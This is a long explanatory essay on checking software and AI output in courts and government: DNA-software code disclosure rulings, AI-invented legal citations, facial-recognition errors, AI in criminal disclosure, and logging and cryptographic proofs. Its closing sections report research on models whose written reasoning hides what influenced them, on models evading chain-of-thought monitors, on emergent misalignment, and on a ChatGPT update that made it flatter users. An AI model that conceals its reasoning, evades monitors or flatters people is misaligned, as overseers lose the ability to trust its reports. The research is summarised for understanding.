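Cybergenetics owns TrueAllele, a commercial rival of STRmix, and treats its source code as a trade secret. Companies like Cybergenetics argue that validation studies are enough to show a program works, and that competitors could copy valuable code if it leaked. In 2015 Cybergenetics announced the sixth peer-reviewed study to support TrueAllele's reliability.

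Defendants object that developers usually carry out these studies themselves, and that the studies miss rare faults. The Queensland fault supports them. By the 3/n bound, a study of 439 samples, the number in the FST study, could find no failures even if the true failure rate were 0.7%, about seven times the rate at which the STRmix fault occurred in South Australia and New Zealand. Lawyers also want to know what assumptions the programmers made. An article in The Champion (2018), a magazine for American defence lawyers, compares running a program to walking through a house, and reading its source code to seeing the blueprints.

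Corey Pickett was accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. The trial judge held a *Frye hearing*, at which a judge decides whether scientists generally accept a new technique. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him, and the judge refused.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing novel software of this kind can see the code, bug reports and records of changes under a protective order if he shows a particular need for them. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The court reasoned that trade-secret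 law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, and that a protective order already does that.

The judges made mistakes in two of their examples. They wrote that analysts discovered STRmix's errors in 2015 after a court forced its developers to reveal the code, but the developers' records show that the Queensland laboratory had reported the fault in 2014. They also wrote that FST "had to be eliminated" because of the 2017 review, although the laboratory that used FST had stopped doing so before the code became public. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the court to reconsider because of incorrect information. The mistakes weaken the judges' evidence that reading code finds faults, but not their argument that a protective order would protect the company.

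A year later, in *People v Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the code. According to Quimbee's *People v. Wakefield*, the code had about 170,000 lines and had gone through 25 versions. The defence argued that the source code was itself a witness that the accused had a right to confront. The district attorney, Carney (2015), called this "a completely novel argument" in *People v. John Wakefield*, and it failed. According to *Disclosure of Software Source Code Not Required* (Russell and Mann, 2022), the judges thought the trial court had properly admitted the evidence without disclosure.

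The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The New Jersey judges decided, before trial, what the defence needed to challenge the software, while the New York judges decided, after a conviction, whether the trial judge could reasonably find that scientists accepted it. One New York judge suggested in a separate opinion that a court could order access under a protective order in a future case, so the question of access remains open there, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2022). The same court had ruled in 2020 that FST's output should not have been admitted without a full hearing, according to the legal blog post *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022). Prosecutors have since argued that *Wakefield* makes further hearings on TrueAllele unnecessary.

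General acceptance is a poor test of whether a program works. Scientists may accept a mathematical method when nobody independent has checked that the software follows it. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president recommended checking both the method and the software, and the *Pickett* judges found that nobody had done the software check for TrueAllele. New Jersey's approach is better on this point because it lets the defence check the software.

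### What reading the code cannot show

Reading the code can show whether a program follows its method, but not whether the method is right. In a Pennsylvania case, three ways of analysing the same DNA mixture gave ratios of 13,000, 23 million and 189 billion. According to Cybergenetics, its program produced the highest ratio because it used more of the data. That may be a good reason to prefer its result, but it is a claim about statistics and biology. Confirming that all three calculations were free of coding errors would not show which figure a jury should trust.

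The code also contains no record of what happened in a particular case. An expert who read every line of the Alcotest's program would not have learned that somebody had skipped a temperature check. An analyst using a DNA program usually has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result even when the software works correctly. The program also can't be used to determine how the DNA got there. In New York's validation study, some objects that staff had cleaned with bleach and ethanol still had DNA on them from people who were not supposed to have touched them.

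Experts may inspect a different version of a program from the one the police or laboratory used. Matthews and colleagues had to imitate the original FST by switching off the added function, because the laboratory had released only the later code. To address this problem, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered changes to the Alcotest so that only Draeger could revise the source code and each report would show the software version. A driver's lawyer can then check whether the experts examined the version that produced the reading.

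## How does unchecked AI output reach court filings and official decisions?

Lawyers, judges' staff, consultants and police officers have put chatbot output into official documents without checking it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on *large language models*, which learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to predict what to write. Reading a chatbot's source code would not reveal that it was about to invent a court case, because no line of the program contains the mistake.

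### Why a false citation looks like a real one

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the ones already there, selects one and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(passage) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second, and so on. A high value means that these words tend to follow one another, not that the passage is true. For a famous case, the likeliest citation is usually correct because it appears many times in the text the model learned from. On an obscure point of housing law, the likeliest continuation may look like a citation without being a real one.

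Legal citations are easy to imitate because they all follow the same format, as the French lawyer Damien Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) discusses a typical false citation. A barrister in a homelessness case relied on *El Gendi v Camden*, supposedly judgment 2435 of 2020 in the High Court's administrative list. No such case exists, and the real judgment 2435 is about a charity's business rates. But the name, the London borough, the year and the court were all plausible, so nobody could have told that the citation was false without looking it up. The barrister denied using AI, and the court never established where the citation came from.

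Most public AI tools do not search a legal database when someone asks them for case law, according to the Canadian legal magazine National Magazine (2026). Specialist research tools retrieve real documents and supply them to the model, which reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools still hallucinated (produced plausible falsehoods) 17% to 33% of the time, though the tests used older products.

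A false summary can be harder to spot than an invented case, because its source exists. The barrister in *Ayinde* also wrote that a section of the Housing Act "requires" councils to house people while they review a decision, when the section says that a council "may" do so. In a tax appeal described by the High Court, a man used AI to prepare arguments that cited genuine cases, but none of the cases supported his point. Somebody who checked only that each case existed would have found nothing wrong. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes another kind of mistake, an argument that subtly harms the client making it.

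An AI model generates true and false sentences in the same way, so a reader can't tell from the wording which are false. The Post Office's Horizon accounting system had a similar problem, because a branch's accounts could balance whether or not a reported shortfall was real.

### Lawyers' filings

The *Ayinde* case began when Haringey council did not house a homeless man while it reviewed his application. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, brought his claim. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted it and cited five cases that did not exist. She or the law centre could have looked for them on the National Archives' free website, but the law centre did not check the citations of the barristers it hired.

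The council's solicitor looked for the cited cases and wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find them. After a second letter, the law centre sent him a reply that Forey had drafted. It described the problem as "cosmetic errors" and said that the citations were "easily explained", but did not explain them. Like the Post Office, the law centre gave an assurance when asked to check.

A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The council had by then given Ayinde somewhere to live, so the false cases had not affected the result. Forey later said she might have used AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The High Court thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and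 there were questions about her supervision, but referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

The High Court dealt at the same time with the case of Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing a bank for £89.4 million. He had done his own legal research with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor copied it into a witness statement without checking it. A barrister who saw the papers advised against the application but, according to the solicitor's side, did not point out the false citations. A judge's assistant then checked all 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the dispute. One of the invented rulings was attributed to the judge deciding the application. She dismissed the application, and the High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

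The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, has since made the same mistake while opposing appeals by two people facing extradition to Romania. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that the CPS cited two non-existent cases in its written grounds, that a junior barrister repeated them in a second document, and that nobody noticed when a judge considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed. According to Legal Futures, the junior barrister queried them internally shortly before the appellants' side did. The CPS dropped the two cases from its next document without saying why.

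The CPS later told the court that the cases had probably come from AI but blamed "human error in the failure to verify". It reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems, according to Rowe in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*. The CPS called it an isolated incident. The judge accepted the CPS's apology because the errors were found before the hearing.

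A second case became public in November 2026. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, summarising a report in The Guardian, says that a senior prosecutor relied in detail on a non-existent Court of Appeal ruling while defending a decision to prosecute a child. The ruling probably came from an AI summary in an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant a real ruling from 15 years earlier, an explanation two judges called unsatisfactory. The false citation did not change the result. The CPS already required a person to review AI output, but a lawyer who did not recognise a search result as AI output would not know that the requirement applied.

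### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It excludes mere allegations, apart from some that Charlotin includes at his discretion. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Charlotin finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and the total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026. It had been 1,455 in May. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

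Robert also reports that the number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. He may be right, but courts rule on a filing some time after receiving it, so a recent fall can partly reflect decisions that have not yet appeared or that he has yet to find. The 117 cases he had logged for the fourth quarter covered less than eight weeks.

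The list is certainly incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons:

- Nobody spots many of the errors.
- Judges do not mention all the errors that people do spot.
- Most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach the databases that researchers can search.

Coverage outside the United States is thinner still. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones. In Canada, National Magazine counted 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of those decisions.

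Charlotin doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is reasonable given the vast number of filings courts handle. But nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated research, so the error rate can't be calculated. The count is best read as a record of the mistakes that somebody checked for and found.

### Judges' orders

An opponent and a judge each have a chance to catch a false citation in a lawyer's filing before it affects a decision. When the mistake is in the judge's own order, the parties have to find it after the order has taken effect.

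Unchecked AI output reached decisions in two American federal courts in July 2025. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in state schools. His order named people and parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and made claims the evidence did not support. Lawyers for the state pointed out the errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Wingate replaced the order with a backdated, corrected version, removed the original from the public record and called the errors "clerical".

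Three days later, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a case about a drug company's shares. The defendants' lawyers had found invented quotations in it. They had also found claims that the ruling said other judges had refused to dismiss, when anyone who opened those judges' decisions would have seen that they had dismissed them.

Both judges admitted the cause only after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, one of Wingate's law clerks had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile information from the court file, and the court published an early draft that had missed its normal review. Fox News reports that an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, which the judge's policy already forbade.

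The two judges have adopted different remedies. Neals issued a written ban on AI and added levels of review. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft and staff to print and attach each cited case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate's rule looks more useful, because an intern can break a ban without anyone noticing. It is hard to attach a printout of a case that does not exist, though the rule will not stop someone from misreading a real one.

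### Official advice

Consultants' reports and police briefings can affect many people, but there is no opposing lawyer with a reason to check every reference. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. The report also contained other false references and an invented quotation from the court case in which the government had conceded that Robodebt was unlawful.

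Deloitte or the department could have found the false quotation by opening the judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model, and it repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, which is possible because the consultants had other evidence. Still, the corrections are awkward because the report was meant to give assurance about an automated system.

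In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the group intelligence that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. A list of past fixtures would have shown the error. When MPs asked about it, Chief Constable Craig Guildford first attributed it to an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

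The invented match was only one item in the intelligence, so the ban can't be attributed to AI. The police inspectorate concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. An officer in that position has little reason to question a convenient fact from a chatbot or a colleague.

### Facial recognition and police reports

Facial-recognition software can also produce plausible output that is wrong. It compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, the closest match will be an innocent person.

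In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to an old driving-licence photograph of him. The police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had seen only the shop's video, not the theft. She was comparing the same poor image with a man whom the software had selected for his resemblance to it, so her choice seemed to confirm the match without being independent evidence. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial-recognition result or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

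An American judge took a similar view of a match in Cleveland, Ohio. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, by a group of British legal researchers (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), describes how police used the match to get a warrant to search a man's home in a murder case. The judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which was not enough to justify a search, and excluded the suspected murder weapon that officers had found there. Nobody had shown that the match was wrong, but like an anonymous tip, it needed other evidence to support it.

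Some police forces also use language models to write reports. Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, turns body camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In Heber City, Utah, a draft described an officer turning into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error before signing, but an officer writing up several incidents at the end of a shift could easily miss it if the software attributed a bystander's words to the suspect.

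This output is easier to check than a Horizon balance because the officer was at the scene and the recording still exists. It is harder to find out later whether the officer or the AI wrote a disputed sentence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, and that an Axon manager had defended this by saying it spared police and prosecutors disclosure problems. California has since required its police to keep the first draft and to say when they have used AI. Lawal and colleagues want British police to disclose AI use too, and warn that the English presumption that computers work properly could extend to these reports.

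### Why a human check often fails

An extra reader adds very little when each reader assumes that somebody else has checked. Organisations often respond to AI errors by promising that a person will review the output, but in several of these cases more than one person already had the chance to check. Al-Haroun's solicitor trusted his client's research, and Haringey Law Centre trusted its barrister. In the extradition case, a barrister at first repeated the CPS's citations.

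Other people did check, but used the same source again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations notorious, the court ordered the lawyers to produce the rulings they had cited. They asked ChatGPT, which supplied invented text for the invented cases. The judge held two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. Three years later, a Louisiana lawyer learned from his clerk that a draft contained fabricated quotations. The Straits Times reports that he told the chatbot Claude to correct them and submitted the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

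Even a careful reviewer may suffer from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the suggestions were accurate. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The average diagnostic score was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group did worse despite their training and having the patients' details in front of them. However, the trial was small, and real tools do not usually make mistakes in half of all cases.

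Experience seems to reduce people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions, but doesn't eliminate it. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figure for the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Assessing a mammogram requires judgment, so these results may exaggerate the danger for a lawyer who only has to check whether a case exists. They are more relevant to an officer comparing two similar faces.

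Other research suggests that the main problem may not be that the advice comes from a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence that people followed a prediction from an algorithm more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier of algorithms, but the two earlier experiments, with members of the public, gave the same result. However, the decision participants made was hypothetical and harmed nobody.

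The studies are compatible because the medical experiments compare good advice with bad, while the Dutch ones compare a machine's advice with a person's. People may defer to bad advice from either. Haringey Law Centre deferred to bad advice because it had never checked the citations of human barristers. After the case, its chief executive told staff to check them all. This rule is better than one covering only AI because staff do not have to know how the barrister did the research.

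### How AI differs from Horizon

Horizon was meant to give the same total for the same entries, whereas chatbots usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This can make an error easier to notice, because conflicting answers cannot both be right, but it also makes the error hard to reproduce in court. Unless someone has recorded the question, the answer and the version of the model, an expert may be unable to recreate what the official saw.

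The user of a chatbot can also often check the answer. Lee Castleton could not open Fujitsu's keystroke log, but anyone with an internet connection can look up an English judgment. In a 2023 tax case, Mrs Harber unknowingly relied on nine fake rulings. She asked how the tribunal could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied the full judgments, which were also on public websites that Mrs Harber had not known about.

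A third difference is that there were public warnings about AI. The Post Office told courts that Horizon was robust and prosecuted people who said otherwise, whereas English barristers, solicitors and judges all had official guidance about invented citations before the *Ayinde* judgment. The guidance makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient" and asked the professional bodies to consider urgently what more they should do.

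These differences matter less when the person harmed by the output cannot check it. Williams could not inspect the software that matched his photograph, just as a sub-postmaster could not inspect Horizon. Owners can also react similarly. The CPS's review of its lawyer's other cases was much better than anything the Post Office did in 2010, but the explanations "cosmetic", "clerical" and, at first, a web search all discouraged further questions.

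### AI in criminal disclosure

The British government plans to use AI in disclosure, a part of the prosecution process where mistakes would be hard to spot. Police officers currently review any material that could be relevant to an investigation and summarise each file. Prosecutors rely on this work to decide what to hand over to the defence. In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, published in July 2026, the Home Office promises legislation to let officers use AI to identify, sort and compile files. PoliceAI, a new national centre, will test tools that write the summaries, aiming to introduce them in every force in 2027.

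The practical case for this is strong. According to the Home Office, an average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. Tired officers miss things, and the defence can also suffer when the police have no time to look. In 2022–23, officers spent about 532,000 hours on disclosure and case files for cases in which prosecutors then took no further action.

The Home Office offers three main safeguards:

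- A national forum will oversee disclosure technology. Its members will come from the police, the judiciary, prosecutors and government. The announcement does not mention defence lawyers.
- PoliceAI says that forces will get tools that have been "rigorously tested" and that national standards will apply. The announcement does not say what proportion of relevant documents a tool may miss.
- Officers will continue to exercise professional judgment.

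Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports that experts expect the reforms to change what prosecutors and defence lawyers fight about. The defence can catch a fake case cited by a prosecutor by looking it up, but if software overlooks an email that would have helped the accused, the defence receives a shorter list of documents and has nothing to challenge. The Serious Fraud Office's old search program missed words followed by a full stop, and did so for years before one defendant's lawyers learned of it.

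An officer who spot-checks the results is also unlikely to notice what the software missed. Suppose that 400 of the 4 million documents would help the defence (the 4 million is real, but the other numbers in this example are invented). The software finds 95% of the 400 and misses 20, which are among the 3,960,000 documents it sets aside as irrelevant. If an officer reads 1,000 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, the chance of finding even one of the 20 is about 0.5%. To have a 95% chance, the officer would have to read about 550,000.

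A summary raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If it leaves out the one sentence in a long message that supports the suspect's account, an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to open the message. The officer could check the summary against the message, but that would take the time the summary is meant to save.

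## What can be verified about an AI output, and what is only assured?

An outsider can verify much about how an AI system produced an output, but checking whether the output is true requires comparing it with evidence from outside the system.

In an invented example, a woman applies for a disability benefit meant for people who cannot walk 200 metres on most days. She tells the interviewer that she can get to the corner shop on a good day, but has only two or three good days a month. A language model's summary of the 50-page transcript includes the line "Can walk to the corner shop". An official relies on that line and refuses her claim. The Home Office piloted a similar tool on asylum interviews in 2024, though only as an aid to the officials deciding the cases.

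The woman could ask five questions about the summary, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model, settings and input produced it? | A log made at the time, or a cryptographic proof |
| Has anyone altered it since? | Hashes and signatures, with a copy held outside the office |
| Can anyone reproduce it? | The same model, run again under the same conditions |
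| How often are summaries like this wrong? | A test on representative interviews |
| Is this one right? | The transcript or recording, and what she says about it |

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The office needs a log entry made when the model writes the summary. It should contain the exact version of the model, its settings, the full instructions, the transcript and the output. The instructions matter because a model told to keep to one page may drop a qualification it would otherwise include. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign group's critique of the asylum tool, objects that nothing guarantees officials will use the same instructions in every case.

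A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The office can use hashes to protect its log:

1. The system hashes each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it, so hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).
2. It signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature.
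3. Each day, the office sends the latest hash to somebody outside, such as a court or a time-stamping service.

If an employee later edits entry 57 to add the missing words, its hash and every later hash will no longer match. The signature alone would not reveal the edit, because the office holds the key and could rebuild and re-sign the whole chain. But the office can't change the hash the court has already received. If Horizon had kept such a log, Fujitsu's engineers could not have altered a branch's past transactions unnoticed.

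The log does not show that an entry was true when the system made it. A supplier might record the name of its best model while running a cheaper one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives this possibility as a reason for wanting stronger evidence.

### Running the same prompt again

An operator can turn off a chatbot's random choice of tokens by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the model always take the likeliest one. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their results, and so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

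(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A real model keeps more digits but adds up thousands of numbers at a time. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. In a 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason for the differences. If "some days" and "most days" are almost equally likely as the next words, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the model then continues the summary from the words it chose.

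Thinking Machines gave one model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all the answers matched. This method is slower, by about 34% according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells AI models for editing code.

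A benefits office could probably accept that delay. It would also have to keep the model and the software that runs it, which may be impossible if it rents access from a company that retires old models. A re-run that gave different words would be evidence of tampering only if the office had used the slower method from the start.

### Proof that a stated model ran

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a supplier show that it carried out a particular calculation without revealing the model's private contents. *NanoZK* (2026) describes one way to do this for a language model, which consists of layers that each pass numbers on to the next:

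1. The supplier publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Like a hash, this fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. While the model runs, the supplier hashes the numbers that pass between layers.
3. For each layer, it generates a proof that the committed weights turn the incoming numbers into the outgoing ones.
4. The person checking verifies every proof and confirms that the commitment belongs to the model that the supplier announced.

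The proof is quick to check but slow to generate. According to Xia and colleagues, one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes to prove. The woman's transcript might come to 25,000 tokens, and a model makes a new pass for each token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. The estimate for the commitments looks too pessimistic, because a supplier can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the result.

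Newer programs prove a whole answer at once. One handles 86 tokens a minute with a model of only 270 million weights, so a 300-token summary would take about three and a half minutes. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to prove 53 tokens a second with a model of 31 billion weights. At that speed, the summary would take about six seconds, and proving time would no longer be much of an objection. The claim comes from the company's own blog, and nobody has reviewed it.

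Some methods need less computation than a full proof but give weaker guarantees. Special hardware can certify what it ran, but the office has to trust the manufacturer. Several suppliers can run the same prompt and compare results, which works as long as one of them is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes revealing only the numbers along one path through the model. The supplier can commit to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for the same model took 388 seconds.

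Suppose the office had all of this evidence: the log identifies the model, the court's copy of the hash matches, a re-run produces the same words and the proof is valid. The summary would still omit that the woman has only two or three good days a month, and each identical re-run would repeat the omission. The evidence does establish which version of the model wrote the summary, which the office needs to know before it can apply any test results to her case.

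### How often are such summaries wrong?

To measure an error rate, the office should select interviews that resemble its caseload. Reviewers should list the important facts in each transcript before seeing the model's summary, then compare the two and count both omissions and false statements.

The closest published test is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists reviewed every summary before an official could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The evaluation found that decisions made with summaries were of similar quality to those made without. The officials never saw the summaries that were removed, so the result would apply to a full launch only if specialists kept checking every summary, which would use up some of the time the tool saves.

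The pilot was also small. About six of the 26 officials who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Open Rights Group points out that nobody has published how the errors were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. A small test can't show this reliably. In a hypothetical test, specialists find errors in 27 of 300 interview summaries, a rate of 9% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 12%. If only 20 of the interviews used an interpreter and none of those 20 summaries was wrong, the error rate for people who need an interpreter could still be as high as 15%, using the 3/n rule for a 95% upper limit.

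The average rate also understates the risk for the woman, because her summary is one that somebody disputes.

### Checking the summary against the interview

The official can check whether "Can walk to the corner shop" is right by opening the transcript. If each line of the summary cited the page it came from, the official could find the words about good days in a minute or two. The Home Office's summaries had no references because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple for the pilot. Some officials said they saved little time as a result.

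References help officials check only what the summary includes. If the model had left out the woman's walking altogether, only someone who read the whole transcript would notice. Officials in the pilot reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster with a summary, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without one and 49 with it. An office could read the full transcript only when it is about to refuse a claim. That would protect claimants from most harmful omissions while keeping the time saved on the claims it accepts.

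The woman is the best person to spot the mistake, if the office shows her the summary before it decides. Asylum applicants do not get that chance, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service. The lawyers understood that officials did not tell applicants they were using AI. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the Home Office would keep inaccurate summaries from caseworkers, the minister stressed that the tool was only an aid and could not decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). But the official in the example also made the decision personally, relying on a false summary.

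Even the transcript may contain a mistake by the typist or interpreter, which a recording could reveal. A perfect record of what she said would still not prove how far she can walk, so the office needs medical evidence for that.

### Does the model's explanation show how it reached its answer?

The official could also ask the model why it left out the good days. It would probably give a plausible reason, but that reason is another output, and the model may have produced it differently from the summary.

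A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the calculation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the calculations inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

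Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the test is severe because a model can use such a hint without much thought.

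Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported more encouraging results in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the written steps revealed much more about what it was doing. This helps someone monitoring a model for a complicated plan. It helps less with the benefit claim, because a model can drop half a sentence from a summary without any written reasoning. Researchers were still working on the general question in November 2026, when Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed to assess OpenAI's models. According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine several claims, including that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developer's controls.

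### Why AI defects resist repair

The Alcotest's buffer overflow came from one identifiable mistake in the code, but when a language model leaves out the word "only" or the number of good days, no single line of code causes the omission. It results from billions of weights acting together, and the same weights produce the model's correct sentences.

Some defects in AI systems are still ordinary bugs. If the software around the model had cut off the transcript at page 40, a programmer could find the fault and correct it. When the model itself is at fault, the office has less certain options:

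- It can change the instructions, for example by telling the model always to state how often a claimant can do something. The model might then invent a frequency when the claimant never gave one.
- It can add a second program to catch suspicious summaries, which will miss some and wrongly flag others.
- It can ask the supplier to retrain the model on corrected examples, which changes weights that other tasks depend on.

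In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that retraining a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, it gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions that had nothing to do with code. Their examples were deliberately bad, so a well-meant correction should do less damage, but nobody could have predicted the result by reading the training data.

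OpenAI had a more ordinary failure in April 2025, when an update intended to improve ChatGPT made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests before release had looked good. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. This is the most dependable repair available for a model, but it also brings back the old version's defects.

Outputs that the defect has already falsified are also harder to correct. Fujitsu could search its records for duplicated cash deliveries, but an office can't find omissions by searching its summaries. If the office had refused 10,000 claims using the same model, and each transcript took 72 minutes to read, reading them all to find the harmed claimants would take 12,000 hours. With a good log, the office would at least know which 10,000 transcripts to read.

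### System cards and outside evaluators

AI developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe a model, the tests they ran on it and its known weaknesses. These are often detailed and sometimes unflattering, but they cover the model in general. The developer has not tested the model on benefit interviews with a particular office's instructions. An official who cited the card to defend the refusal would be offering an assurance instead of a check of the output.

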